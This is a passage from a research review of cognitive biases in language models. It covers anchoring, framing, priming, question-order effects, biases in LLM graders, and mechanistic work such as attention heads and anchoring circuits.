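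When GPT-4o was asked which of two candidates to interview, it picked the one whose good traits were listed first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked each in 47.5% of pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose every time, pointing out that the two had the same characteristics.

Hämäläinen then asked the models to rate each candidate separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Many pairs tied, but when the ratings differed, the models usually rated the candidate whose bad traits came first higher.

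| Model | Good traits first rated higher | Bad traits first rated higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

This is a recency effect, in which the latest information counts most. GPT-4o therefore showed primacy in one task and recency in the other, even though the descriptions were the same. Hämäläinen used only one wording for each task, so other wordings might give different results. But identical candidates should get identical ratings, and Gemini's preference is far too consistent to be chance.

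### Do newer models lean the other way?

Kraishan took 30 of Malberg and colleagues' vignettes, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, counts twice because Kraishan tested it both as a reasoning model and as an ordinary one. Each model answered every version of a vignette ten times at each setting. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score is supposed to mean a shift in the human direction:

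score = k × (average treatment option − average control option) / (number of options − 1)

The marketing budget question has 11 options, from option 1 (0%) to option 11 (100%). Suppose a model's answers average 6.0 (a 50% budget share) without the anchor and 7.6 (66%) with it. With k = 1, the score is (7.6 − 6.0) / 10 = 0.16. Kraishan's average score for anchoring was almost the same.

| Bias | Average score | Direction in the seven models | p-value, corrected for six tests |
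|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human direction in all seven | 0.037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite in all seven | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite in all seven | 0.256 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | Opposite in all seven | 0.227 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | Opposite in all seven | 0.197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | Opposite in six | 0.256 |

Only anchoring and framing have statistically significant effects. Loss aversion has the largest average effect, but it is not significant because results varied widely across its five vignettes.

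Kraishan collected 12,350 answers but tested each bias with only five vignettes, and repeated sampling can't make up for so few. If a bias had no real effect, all five vignettes would still show an effect in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen (2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25%), so agreement among them isn't enough on its own to reach the usual 5% threshold. The effects must also be similar in size, as they were for framing. Agreement among the seven models doesn't solve the problem, because they all answered the same vignettes.

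Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational answers may have pushed them past neutrality. This is plausible for loss aversion, where a model could get a strongly negative score just by always taking a gamble that is the better choice. It is less plausible for framing, because a rational model would treat the two descriptions equally and score zero, while a reversed score means the model favors the negative one.

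A simpler explanation may be that the two studies subtract in opposite orders. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, and they set k for that order. Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer. Suppose a model reacts to framing as people do, rating a proposal 5 out of 7 when the description is positive and 3 when it is negative. With k = 1, Malberg and colleagues' formula gives (5 − 3) / 5 = 0.40, and Kraishan's gives (3 − 5) / 6 = −0.33. These are very close to the two studies' averages for framing, 0.41 and −0.336.

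Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's values of k as specified. If this means the values were unchanged, human-like behaviour would appear as a reversal. Anchoring could still have kept its sign, because the benchmark's full formula can measure each answer's distance from a reference value, such as the anchor. Kraishan has released the code and data, so other researchers can check how the values were applied. Until they do, the reversals are weak evidence that newer models differ from older ones.

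### Is it a bias, a memory or an imitation?

When a model gives the same answers as people in a famous experiment, it may be recalling the experiment. Its training text probably includes articles that print the original questions, people's answers and the correct answers, so recall could make a model look biased or unbiased. Shaki and colleagues summarise a study by Park and colleagues in which GPT-3 replicated only a few of 14 psychology experiments. In six of the others, GPT-3 gave one answer so consistently that changing the condition made almost no difference.

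Researchers can avoid this problem by asking new questions. Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios and Hämäläinen's candidates were created after the original experiments became famous, so a model cannot answer questions about them by repeating remembered text. The framing and anchoring effects in those scenarios are good evidence against simple recall.

A model could still recognise the form of an experiment in a new scenario, because a question like "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" is typical of an anchoring test. Published scenarios can also end up in the training data of later models. Malberg and colleagues published their vignettes in 2024, and Kraishan's models came out in 2025 or later, so some of those models may have been trained on them.

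Shaki and colleagues make a different argument against recall. GPT-3 had probably read that people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand, but it is hard to see how reading this would make the word "left" more probable in an unfamiliar task. The argument is convincing for effects that psychologists measure in milliseconds, but less so for framing, because a model could learn which option most people choose by reading about the experiments.

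Alternatively, the model may imitate how people answer without remembering any particular experiment. People write more warmly about a 90% success rate than about a 10% failure rate, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. Testing the model on new scenarios cannot rule this out, because a model that has learned the habit would apply it to them too.

Effects that reverse the human bias are more informative. The models that preferred to sell losing investments were not copying investors, who typically hold on to them. But the models may have been copying the common advice to "cut your losses". A reversed effect is therefore evidence against imitation of ordinary behaviour, but not against imitation of text in general.

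The distance effect is also hard to explain as imitation. People probably write more comparisons of neighbouring numbers than of distant ones, so a model that imitated their writing would be most confident about neighbours. GPT-3 was instead more confident about distant numbers, though it did not show this pattern with months. Shaki and colleagues suggest that it represents numbers on something like a mental number line, as people may do, but they did not look inside the model to check.

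Saying that a model has a bias describes its behaviour, which may come from imitation. For someone who relies on the answers, the cause matters less than whether the effect recurs when the situation and wording change. Framing and anchoring effects recurred across hundreds of management scenarios. Other effects reversed when the wording or task changed, so testing a single prompt format is not enough to establish that a model shares a human bias. Replacing "less" with "smaller" reversed the size congruity effect in GPT-3, and asking GPT-4o to rate candidates instead of choosing between them reversed its preference.

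### Do the biases come from pretraining or later tuning?

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigated which stage of training causes these biases. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good answers. In a 2024 study with Nir Rosenfeld, the same researchers found that instruction-tuned models often showed stronger biases than the same models before tuning, so tuning seemed to be the cause.

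For the follow-up, Itzhak and colleagues swapped the tuning data between two models. OLMo-7B is normally tuned on a collection of examples called Tulu-2, and T5-11B on one called Flan. They tuned each model three times on each collection, with different random settings each time, and measured 32 biases, 30 of them with Malberg and colleagues' tests. They then treated each model's scores as coordinates and calculated the distances between models.

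| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same tuning data. The pattern also appeared in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had tuned. But the groups of models still overlapped a good deal, since even the larger gap was only about 12%. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment cannot show that the pretraining text causes the difference.

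The two studies are easier to reconcile on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Both models scored close to zero on valid arguments before tuning. After each model was tuned on its usual data, OLMo's score fell to −0.32 and T5's rose to 0.50. After the swap, most versions of each model kept the same direction, though T5's scores were much smaller. Tuning seems to bring out the bias, while the pretrained model largely determines its direction.

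Randomness in training also affects the results. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 three times, changing only the random seed, and its scores for status-quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The first two scores show a bias toward change and the third a bias toward the status quo, so a study that tested only the third version would have missed the opposite result in the other two. Most studies test a single version of each model, because developers usually release only one.

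## Why does irrelevant context change the output?

Nothing in the standard design of a language model makes it ignore irrelevant context. This explains how an irrelevant passage can affect an answer, but not why accounts of failure make a model cautious or why a random number moves an estimate closer to that number. Two further explanations are that models tend to repeat words from the context and that they infer what kind of text they are continuing. The evidence for repetition is more direct, because researchers have switched off the parts of a model that produce it.

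### How attention uses earlier text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. A head works in three steps:

1. It compares the current token's vector with the vector of every token so far and gives each of those tokens a score.
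2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies the information from each token by that token's weight and adds up the results.

The formula for the weights is the same one that turns logits into probabilities:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i and wᵢ is its weight. The exponential of any score is positive, so no weight is exactly zero. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their weights are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

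Small weights can also add up. Suppose one relevant token scores 4 and each token in a 300-token passage about something else scores 0. The passage then gets 85% of that head's weight. If its tokens scored −6 instead, it would get about 1%. Training can teach a model to produce such low scores, but only as far as this improves its predictions. Some designs let heads skip tokens entirely, but they select which tokens to skip by distance or by another learned score, so they can still keep irrelevant text.

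A large attention weight doesn't prove that a token affected the answer, because later layers may cancel its contribution. To show a causal effect, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

### Words become more likely once they have appeared

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that any word in the context becomes more likely to appear in the output, even a randomly chosen one. The paper calls this contextual entrainment. For example, putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. The effect appeared in all five models tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Such words typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could multiply that by 10 to 100, so many remained very unlikely answers.

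The researchers then searched the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B for the ones responsible. They gave each head an on/off switch and trained the switches to favour the right answer over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this method selected 36 heads. The table shows their effect on new questions, with and without a statement about another country's capital.

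| Heads | Statement about another capital | Logit of the right city | Logit of the distracting city | Average rank of the distracting city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on | No | 19.51 | 8.75 | 1,757 |
| All on | Yes | 20.68 | 12.99 | 38 |
| 36 off | No | 19.49 | 7.87 | 1,707 |
| 36 off | Yes | 21.21 | 8.01 | 1,290 |

The statement raised the distracting city's logit by 4.2 with all heads on, but by only 0.1 with the 36 heads off. This is causal evidence that these heads produce most of the effect. The statement still raised the right city's logit with the heads off, so the model could still use the context to identify that the answer should be a capital. Turning the heads off only slightly reduced the model's performance on arithmetic, spelling and translation.

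Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each type of fact and concluded that the heads are task-specific. Later work suggests that these sets share a core of heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* compared one set of 80 heads, chosen using a mixture of 19 types of fact, with sets of 80 chosen for each type separately. Switching off the shared set worked slightly better on average, restoring 1.46 times the lead over the distracting answer that the right answer had lost, compared with 1.40 times for the separate sets. Both figures are above 1, so switching off these heads does more than undo the distraction.

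Repetition seems to explain less of irrelevant context's effect in larger models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and found that whole sentences from the context also become more likely, even false ones. This increase was smaller in larger models, but the context had more influence on the probability of other sentences.

Repetition can't explain why a model says that a man who likes koalas eats eucalyptus leaves, because the word "eucalyptus" is not in the prompt. It also can't explain contrast effects, in which the output moves away from the prime. For example, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that models told to protect a number tend to avoid it in unrelated output.

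### Inferring the kind of text

A model learns from many kinds of text, such as safety reports, advertisements and novels, and each kind tends to continue differently. To predict the next word well, it helps to work out which kind the current text is. On this account, in-context learning is a form of inference, and an irrelevant passage matters because it is a clue to the kind of text:

P(answer | context) = Σₖ P(k | context) × P(answer | k, context)

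Here k stands for a kind of text. Suppose a model has to choose between a careful option and a quicker one, and there is a 10% chance that the text is a "cautious report". In a cautious report, the careful option has a probability of 0.9. In any other text, it has a probability of 0.4. These figures are invented for illustration. The probability of the careful option is then

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45

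Now a stray story about defects comes first, and raises the chance of a cautious report to 50%:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

The answer moves by 20 points, although the story contains no new fact about the task. For the chance that the text is a cautious report to rise from 10% to 50%, such stories would have to appear before this question nine times as often in cautious reports as in other texts. That is plausible for text on the internet, where a defect story and the decision after it usually belong to the same document, but in a chat the two may be unrelated.

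This account is compatible with attention, which could be how a model carries out the inference. It also explains the eucalyptus leaves, since a text that mentions koalas is more likely to mention what they eat. Its weakness is that it can fit almost any result. In the example, the careful option can never rise above 90%, yet GPT-5.6 Sol was cautious 99.5% of the time after reading about failures. One could make the account fit by assuming a kind of text in which caution is almost certain, but nobody has measured these probabilities for the workplace choices. Grammar allows a better test, because researchers can control which pattern the context contains.

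### Evidence from grammar

In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 and five OPT models, all small by current standards, on pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers put up to about 1,000 tokens of other sentences before each pair.

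Earlier grammatical sentences that tested the same rule as the question raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Sentences that broke that rule lowered accuracy by more than 70 points in the largest model, which then usually preferred the ungrammatical sentence. Sentences that broke other rules lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and unrelated Wikipedia passages had almost no effect.

The inference account fits this pattern well. After hundreds of words with the same mistake, another sentence with that mistake is a sensible prediction, while ordinary Wikipedia text gives no reason to expect one. Word repetition explains the pattern less well because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, and Sinha and colleagues found that overlap in words or simple sentence structure could not explain the results. The experiment shows that the context changed the models' accuracy,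 but it is an interpretation that the models inferred a kind of text, since the researchers did not look inside the models.

Sentence structure carries over in a similar way. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, measured the probability of sentences such as "The baker gave the lady the cake". They compared it after a sentence with the same structure ("The girl gave the boy the ball") and after one with the alternative structure ("The girl gave the ball to the boy"):

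priming effect = ln P(target | same structure) − ln P(target | other structure)

When the two sentences shared no words and had no related meanings, structural priming was uneven, with only 26% to 38% of items showing it for both structures. Priming was stronger and more even when the sentences shared words, especially verbs or small words such as "the" and "to". Similar meanings had the same effect, but a weaker one.

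The researchers then used a regression to find what else was associated with stronger priming. Surprising primes had larger effects, as did verbs in a structure they don't usually take. People also show this pattern, called the inverse frequency effect. According to *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), structural priming in people is stronger for rarer constructions and after repeated exposure, and it tends to fade when other material comes in between.

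Inference could also explain the inverse frequency effect, because a rare construction is a stronger clue to what will follow than a common one, which appears in every kind of text. But this part of the evidence is correlational. Rare sentences may differ from common ones in other ways, and the regression explained only about a quarter of the variation. The effect of small words also suggests that simple repetition plays a large part, since structural priming in people does not depend on them.

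Words, constructions and mistakes recur within a text, so a model that adapts to earlier text will predict later text better. Priming therefore looks like a normal part of text prediction, but it becomes a fault when the earlier text is irrelevant to the question.

### Where an anchor acts inside a model

Researchers have traced the effect of stray numbers more closely than that of any other kind of irrelevant context. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the right answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. For one question, the right answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49 days. A sentence before the question said that a slot machine had stopped on one of the anchors. The control prompt kept this sentence but replaced the number with Xs, so the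 comparison isolates the number's effect, which the slot-machine test in SynAnchors does not.

The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, low anchors lowered the estimates of all four models and high anchors raised them. The shifts were 11% to 20% of the range of options for the Qwen models and 2% to 6% for the Llama models.

To trace the effect, they needed a single number that measures it, and chose the difference between two logits:

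m = logit of the right answer − logit of the anchor

For base Qwen, the low anchor reduced m by 1.28 on average, a drop that cuts the odds of the right answer against the anchor to about 28% of what they were. On average, m fell in every model for both anchors.

They then used circuit localisation, which treats the model as a network of components (mainly attention heads and the blocks that process each token between them) and looks for the connections that matter most to m. For each connection, they estimated how much the anchor's effect on it changed m, and ranked the connections by this estimate. To test the circuit formed by the top 5%, they ran the control prompt, kept those connections as they were, and gave every other connection the value it has when the anchor is present. The circuit scores 1 if m stays at its control level and 0 if m drops to its level with the anchor. A score above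 1 means that m rose above its control level.

The table shows the scores for each model's own circuit, the circuit found with the opposite anchor, and the circuit found in the other version of the model.

| Model | Anchor | Own circuit | Circuit from opposite anchor | Circuit from other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | Low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, base | High | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
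| Qwen, tuned | Low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Qwen, tuned | High | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama, base | Low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama, base | High | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama, tuned | Low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Llama, tuned | High | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

In the base models, a circuit from the opposite anchor worked about as well as the model's own circuit, so high and low anchors seem to act through largely the same connections. Results varied much more in the tuned models. Circuits transferred least well between base and tuned versions for low anchors, even though the two versions shared about 65% of their top connections. Instruction tuning therefore seems to change which connections matter most, so a remedy that works on a base model may not work on its tuned version.

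Owusu and colleagues also report a summary score that covers circuits of every size but gives most of its weight to large ones. Nearly all the transfers score high, at 0.89 or more, but random sets of connections, which recovered nothing at 5%, still score at least 0.25. The results for small circuits are therefore better evidence of whether two versions of a model use the same connections.

These interventions provide causal evidence about m, but the evidence linking m to the estimates is only correlational. The correlation ranged from 0.75 for base Llama to 0.18 for tuned Llama, both with high anchors. The circuit may therefore explain little about how far high anchors move tuned Llama's estimates.

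Huang and colleagues, who created SynAnchors, used a different method, activation patching, on the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They added noise to the important words in a prompt, including the anchor and the subject of the question. They then restored the original values for one word in one layer at a time and measured how far the answer's probabilities returned to normal. Restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" helped only before the middle of the model's 32 layers, so they concluded that anchoring is shallow.

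The anchor's influence may not end there. Attention may already have passed the number on to later tokens by the middle layers, and restoring it at its original position would then do nothing. The test also measured any effect on the answer, not only shifts towards the anchor, and it used only ten questions. Still, its results agree with Owusu and colleagues' finding that the important connections start in earlier layers in Llama. In Qwen, they start in the middle and later layers.

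Valencia-Clavijo's *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) divided each prompt into fields and estimated how much the field containing the anchor contributed to the probabilities of the answers. This method attributes the shift to part of the prompt but does not show which parts of the model produce it.

### Do these explanations extend to decisions?

None of these experiments traced what happens inside a model when irrelevant reading changes a decision, so no one has shown what mechanism causes the shifts Zheng and colleagues found. The inference account fits the models' workplace choices, where reading about failure made them more cautious. But it fits their product choices badly, because criticism of the wrong product made the models more likely to choose that product.

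Repetition doesn't explain the product choices well either, because the models answered with a letter rather than a product's name. Researchers could test this explanation directly by switching off the attention heads responsible for repetition in the open-weight models and checking whether the reviews still cause errors.

### Priming through training

A model can also learn an irrelevant association during training, and the effect then lasts beyond a single conversation. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied this with Outlandish, a set of 1,320 short texts that each contain one of 12 keywords. One text associates joy with the colour vermilion. They trained a model on one text at a time, then asked it to complete unrelated sentences, such as one about the colour of polluted water. After training on the text about joy, the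 model sometimes answered that polluted water can be vermilion.

The spread is the keyword's probability in such sentences after training, divided by its probability before. The best predictor of spread was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the original text before training on it. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to spread, while others hardly did. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and in one test three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. Most of the spread was to sentences on the same theme, such as those about other colours.

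To test whether this relation was causal, Sun and colleagues rewrote 48 of the texts that had spread most so that they led up to the keyword gradually, which made it less surprising. The median spread fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, this reduced the spread more than simply rephrasing the texts did, which is good evidence that surprise is a cause of the spread.

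It is less clear why surprise has this effect. A model has to change more to learn a surprising word, and in PaLM 2 the spread increased as the model learned the text. In Gemma and Llama, the two were not linked, and the researchers say they do not yet know the mechanism. When they discarded the largest 8% of the changes that training made to PaLM 2, the median spread fell by 96%, but the model still largely remembered the text. This suggests that a model can learn a fact without spreading it.

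When the researchers put the same texts in the context instead of training on them, a keyword's initial probability predicted its spread much less strongly. Priming through training and priming through context may therefore work differently, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

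## Do earlier test questions change the answers to later ones?

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. 50% said Clinton was when the question about him came first, compared with 57% when it came right after the one about Gore. Gore's figure fell from 68% when his question came first to 60% when it came second. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) starts from this poll to test whether question order affects a language model in the same way.

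Order matters for tests of models because researchers often put many items in one context. They do this mainly to save money. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, calculate that labelling 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 requests with one text and one variable per request. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each request reduces this to 4,000, which saves money because the instructions are repeated less often. Some researchers want a test to resemble real use, where one conversation can contain many questions. Others are copying human questionnaires, which people fill in from start to finish.

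Scores from a shared context mean the same as scores from separate ones only if the items are independent. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, define this as:

Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′)

Here Yᵢ(c) is the model's answer to item i in context c. The equation has to hold for every item and every pair of contexts, so the answer can't depend on which other items are in the prompt, their order, or item i's position among them. But when a model answers the twelfth of 25 items, its context includes the other 24 items and its own first eleven answers, and any of these could affect its twelfth answer.

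### The QQ equality

The order of Gallup's questions changed both politicians' ratings, but it barely changed how many people rated the two differently. That figure was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. According to Kang, the same regularity holds closely in 72 sets of human data. Its name is the QQ (quantum question) equality, because a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement predicts it. For two yes-or-no questions A and B, it says that q is zero:

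q = [P_AB(yes, no) + P_AB(no, yes)] − [P_BA(yes, no) + P_BA(no, yes)]

P_AB is the probability of a pair of answers when question A comes first, and P_BA is the probability when question B does. The equality allows order effects as long as the two answers differ equally often in both orders.

Quantum mathematics isn't necessary to get this result, since simple copying gives it too. Suppose a quarter of second answers copy the first, and the rest are the same as if that question had come first. If 80% say yes to A and 40% say yes to B when each comes first, the rate for B in second place is

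0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

The same calculation takes A from 80% down to 70%. If r is the share of copied answers, the second question shifts by r times the difference between the two first-place rates. The answers can differ only when the second is not a copy, so in either order they differ in

0.75 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 42%

of cases, and q is zero. The equality fails if people copy one answer more readily than the other. If 40% of second answers copy a "yes" but only 10% copy a "no", the answers differ 36% of the time with A first and 48% with B first.

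Copying explains the human data poorly, though. If it were the cause, the shifts would be largest where the two questions' first-place rates are furthest apart, but Kang cites a correlation of only 0.04 between the size of the shift and that gap.

### When a model has no spread of opinion

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from real opinion surveys, three were versions with different names, and five were new. Kang recorded the probabilities of the two permitted answers to the first question, then entered each answer as the model's own reply and asked the second question. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer that followed it gave the probability of every pair of answers without sampling. Kang repeated this with the questions in the opposite order.

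Of the 18 pairs, 13 violated the equality by more than 0.02 and five satisfied it. But the model was almost certain of its answers on 17 of the pairs, with more than 99% of the probability on one option in over half the measurements. Asking it to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll hardly helped, and its answers were still nearly deterministic on seven of the eight pairs tested that way.

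One pair of questions shows why checking such answers against the equality reveals little. With question A first, the model had a 39% probability of answering yes to both questions and a 61% probability of answering no to both. With B first, it always answered no to both. Changing the order therefore shifted the probability of a yes to each question by 39 percentage points. The pair still satisfies the equality because the two answers always matched in both orders.

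The verdicts also depended on which letter stood for which answer. For the 13 pairs whose answers were labelled A and B, Kang ran each pair with the letters both ways round. Swapping them changed the verdict for four pairs. In another case, q was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 is not close to either value.

In a poll, 57% reflects disagreement among people, whereas from a model it would reflect uncertainty about the next token. Qwen3-4B was seldom uncertain, so researchers should check that token probabilities are spread across the possible answers before treating them as survey results. Drawing many answers from one model doesn't create a varied population, although mixing personas or models might come closer. Kang tested only one model, and larger ones may behave differently.

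### Personality questionnaires

The presence of other questions can matter even when their order doesn't. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, each in a fresh conversation. Answers were on a scale of 1 to 5. As more items shared a prompt, GPT-4's answers became more socially desirable:

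| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores moved in this direction for all eight models. Increasing the number of items from one to ten moved scores by 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 and 1.06 for GPT-4. Randomising the order of the items made little difference.

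Salecha and colleagues think the models infer that they are taking a personality test and adjust their answers. Five random items were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single item came from such a survey had about the same effect as giving it five items at once. A tendency to agree with statements may account for some of the change. When the researchers reversed every item, so that agreeing meant having less of the trait, the change in GPT-4's answers fell from about 1.2 standard deviations to 0.54.

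GPT-4's answers to single items were close to 3, the middle of the scale. It may have defaulted to neutral answers on isolated questions, so the one-item scores aren't necessarily its "true" personality either. These models are several generations old, and the effect sizes may not apply to current ones. Kang also mentions work by Sandhan and colleagues, who gave models personality tests with conversational context and found that sensitivity to question order depended on the model.

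### Carry-over in model graders

Many researchers and companies now use models to grade texts, for example by scoring how well a passage answers a search query. Human graders tend to score a passage higher after a run of poor ones, an effect called threshold priming. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models for this effect on ten search topics, with 20 trials for each. Every batch ended with passages that human assessors had scored 2 out of 3. The earlier passages in each batch had either all received a 3 or all received a 0. The table shows the models' scores for the final passages, averaged over the ten topics.

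| Model | After four 3s | After four 0s | After eight 3s | After eight 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o (also called GPT-4 in the paper) | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

This is a contrast effect. With the longer batches, the effect was weak in Llama 2 13B and slightly reversed in Llama 2 70B. The experiment did not include a baseline without earlier passages.

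In a follow-up study, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by giving the grader a personality. A highly agreeable persona reduced it in all eight set-ups for two Llama 3 models and in none for GPT-3.5. Any reduction counted as a success, however small, so a persona with no real effect would succeed in about four of the eight by chance. The researchers did not check whether the scores became more accurate.

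When a model grades one text on several qualities, its earlier scores can also affect later ones. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one answer. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. The first score may have anchored the second, but GPT-4 may also have formed one overall impression of each summary, in which case it would have given similar scores in separate conversations. A second experiment gives clearer evidence of carry-over, though the effect was small. GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed best with the experts' when it scored coherence first (a correlation of 0.40) and slightly less well when it scored coherence third (0.36) or fourth (0.37).

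*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found that most models gave lower scores after seeing details of a previous low grade. With a pass mark of 4 out of 5, the previous grade cut the pass rate by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 points for GPT-4.1. In a test on company data with human labels, a wrong earlier label overturned about 10% of the judgments that had been correct without it.

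### Why accuracy can hide the effect

Pipal and colleagues make a good case that batching is safe on average. They had eight models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, and six of the models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy when the batch grew from one tweet to 100. Token costs fell by more than 80%. But accuracy doesn't measure whether each label was independent of the other tweets in the batch. If a new batch makes 10% of the labels wrong and corrects another 10%, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the labels have changed. Similarly, the unrelated statements about cars and composers changed many of Llama-3's answers but barely lowered its accuracy.

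Xie and Alanwar counted changed answers directly. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to grade a pupil's answer to a biology question as correct, partial or wrong. It graded the answer correct when the answer was presented alone, partial in two random batches of 25, and correct in a third batch. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions did not change the grade.

Reshuffling 2,000 items per task into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions that five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters made about pupils' answers and harmful comments. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than renaming or rewording changed. Agreement with human labels still stayed within 0.033 of its level when items were graded one at a time, on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. On an easy task,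 judging the star ratings of reviews, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed.

Small changes in a score can change many decisions because some items are always close to the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is at the median, the share of decisions that change is

share changed = arccos(1 − D) / π

where D measures how much the scores differ between batches, as a share of their total variance. A D of 1% changes 4.5% of decisions, and a D of 10% changes 14.4%. Reducing D to a tenth of its size therefore removes only about two thirds of the changes.

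Most of the difference between batches came from the order of the items and the position of the one being graded. To find out which parts of the context affected the grading, Xie and Alanwar edited it partway through a batch. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. Hiding only the earlier verdicts would therefore not make the items independent.

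### Several problems in one prompt

Problems with long solutions add more text to the context than labels do, and results for them are mixed. In an early study, *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2024), seven models averaged 75.5% on simple classification tasks when given one item at a time and only slightly less, 72.3%, when given items in batches. The models did worse on reasoning problems when a prompt mixed problems from different sources.

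In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models several mathematics problems in a single prompt. The table compares the models' accuracy on single problems with their average accuracy across prompts of 3 to 12 school problems (GSM8K) or 2 to 5 competition problems (AIME 2024).

| Model | GSM8K, one | GSM8K, several | AIME, one | AIME, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
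| o3-mini | 95.8% | 93.9% | 79.2% | 34.1% |
| o4-mini | 93.7% | 93.1% | 73.3% | 49.7% |
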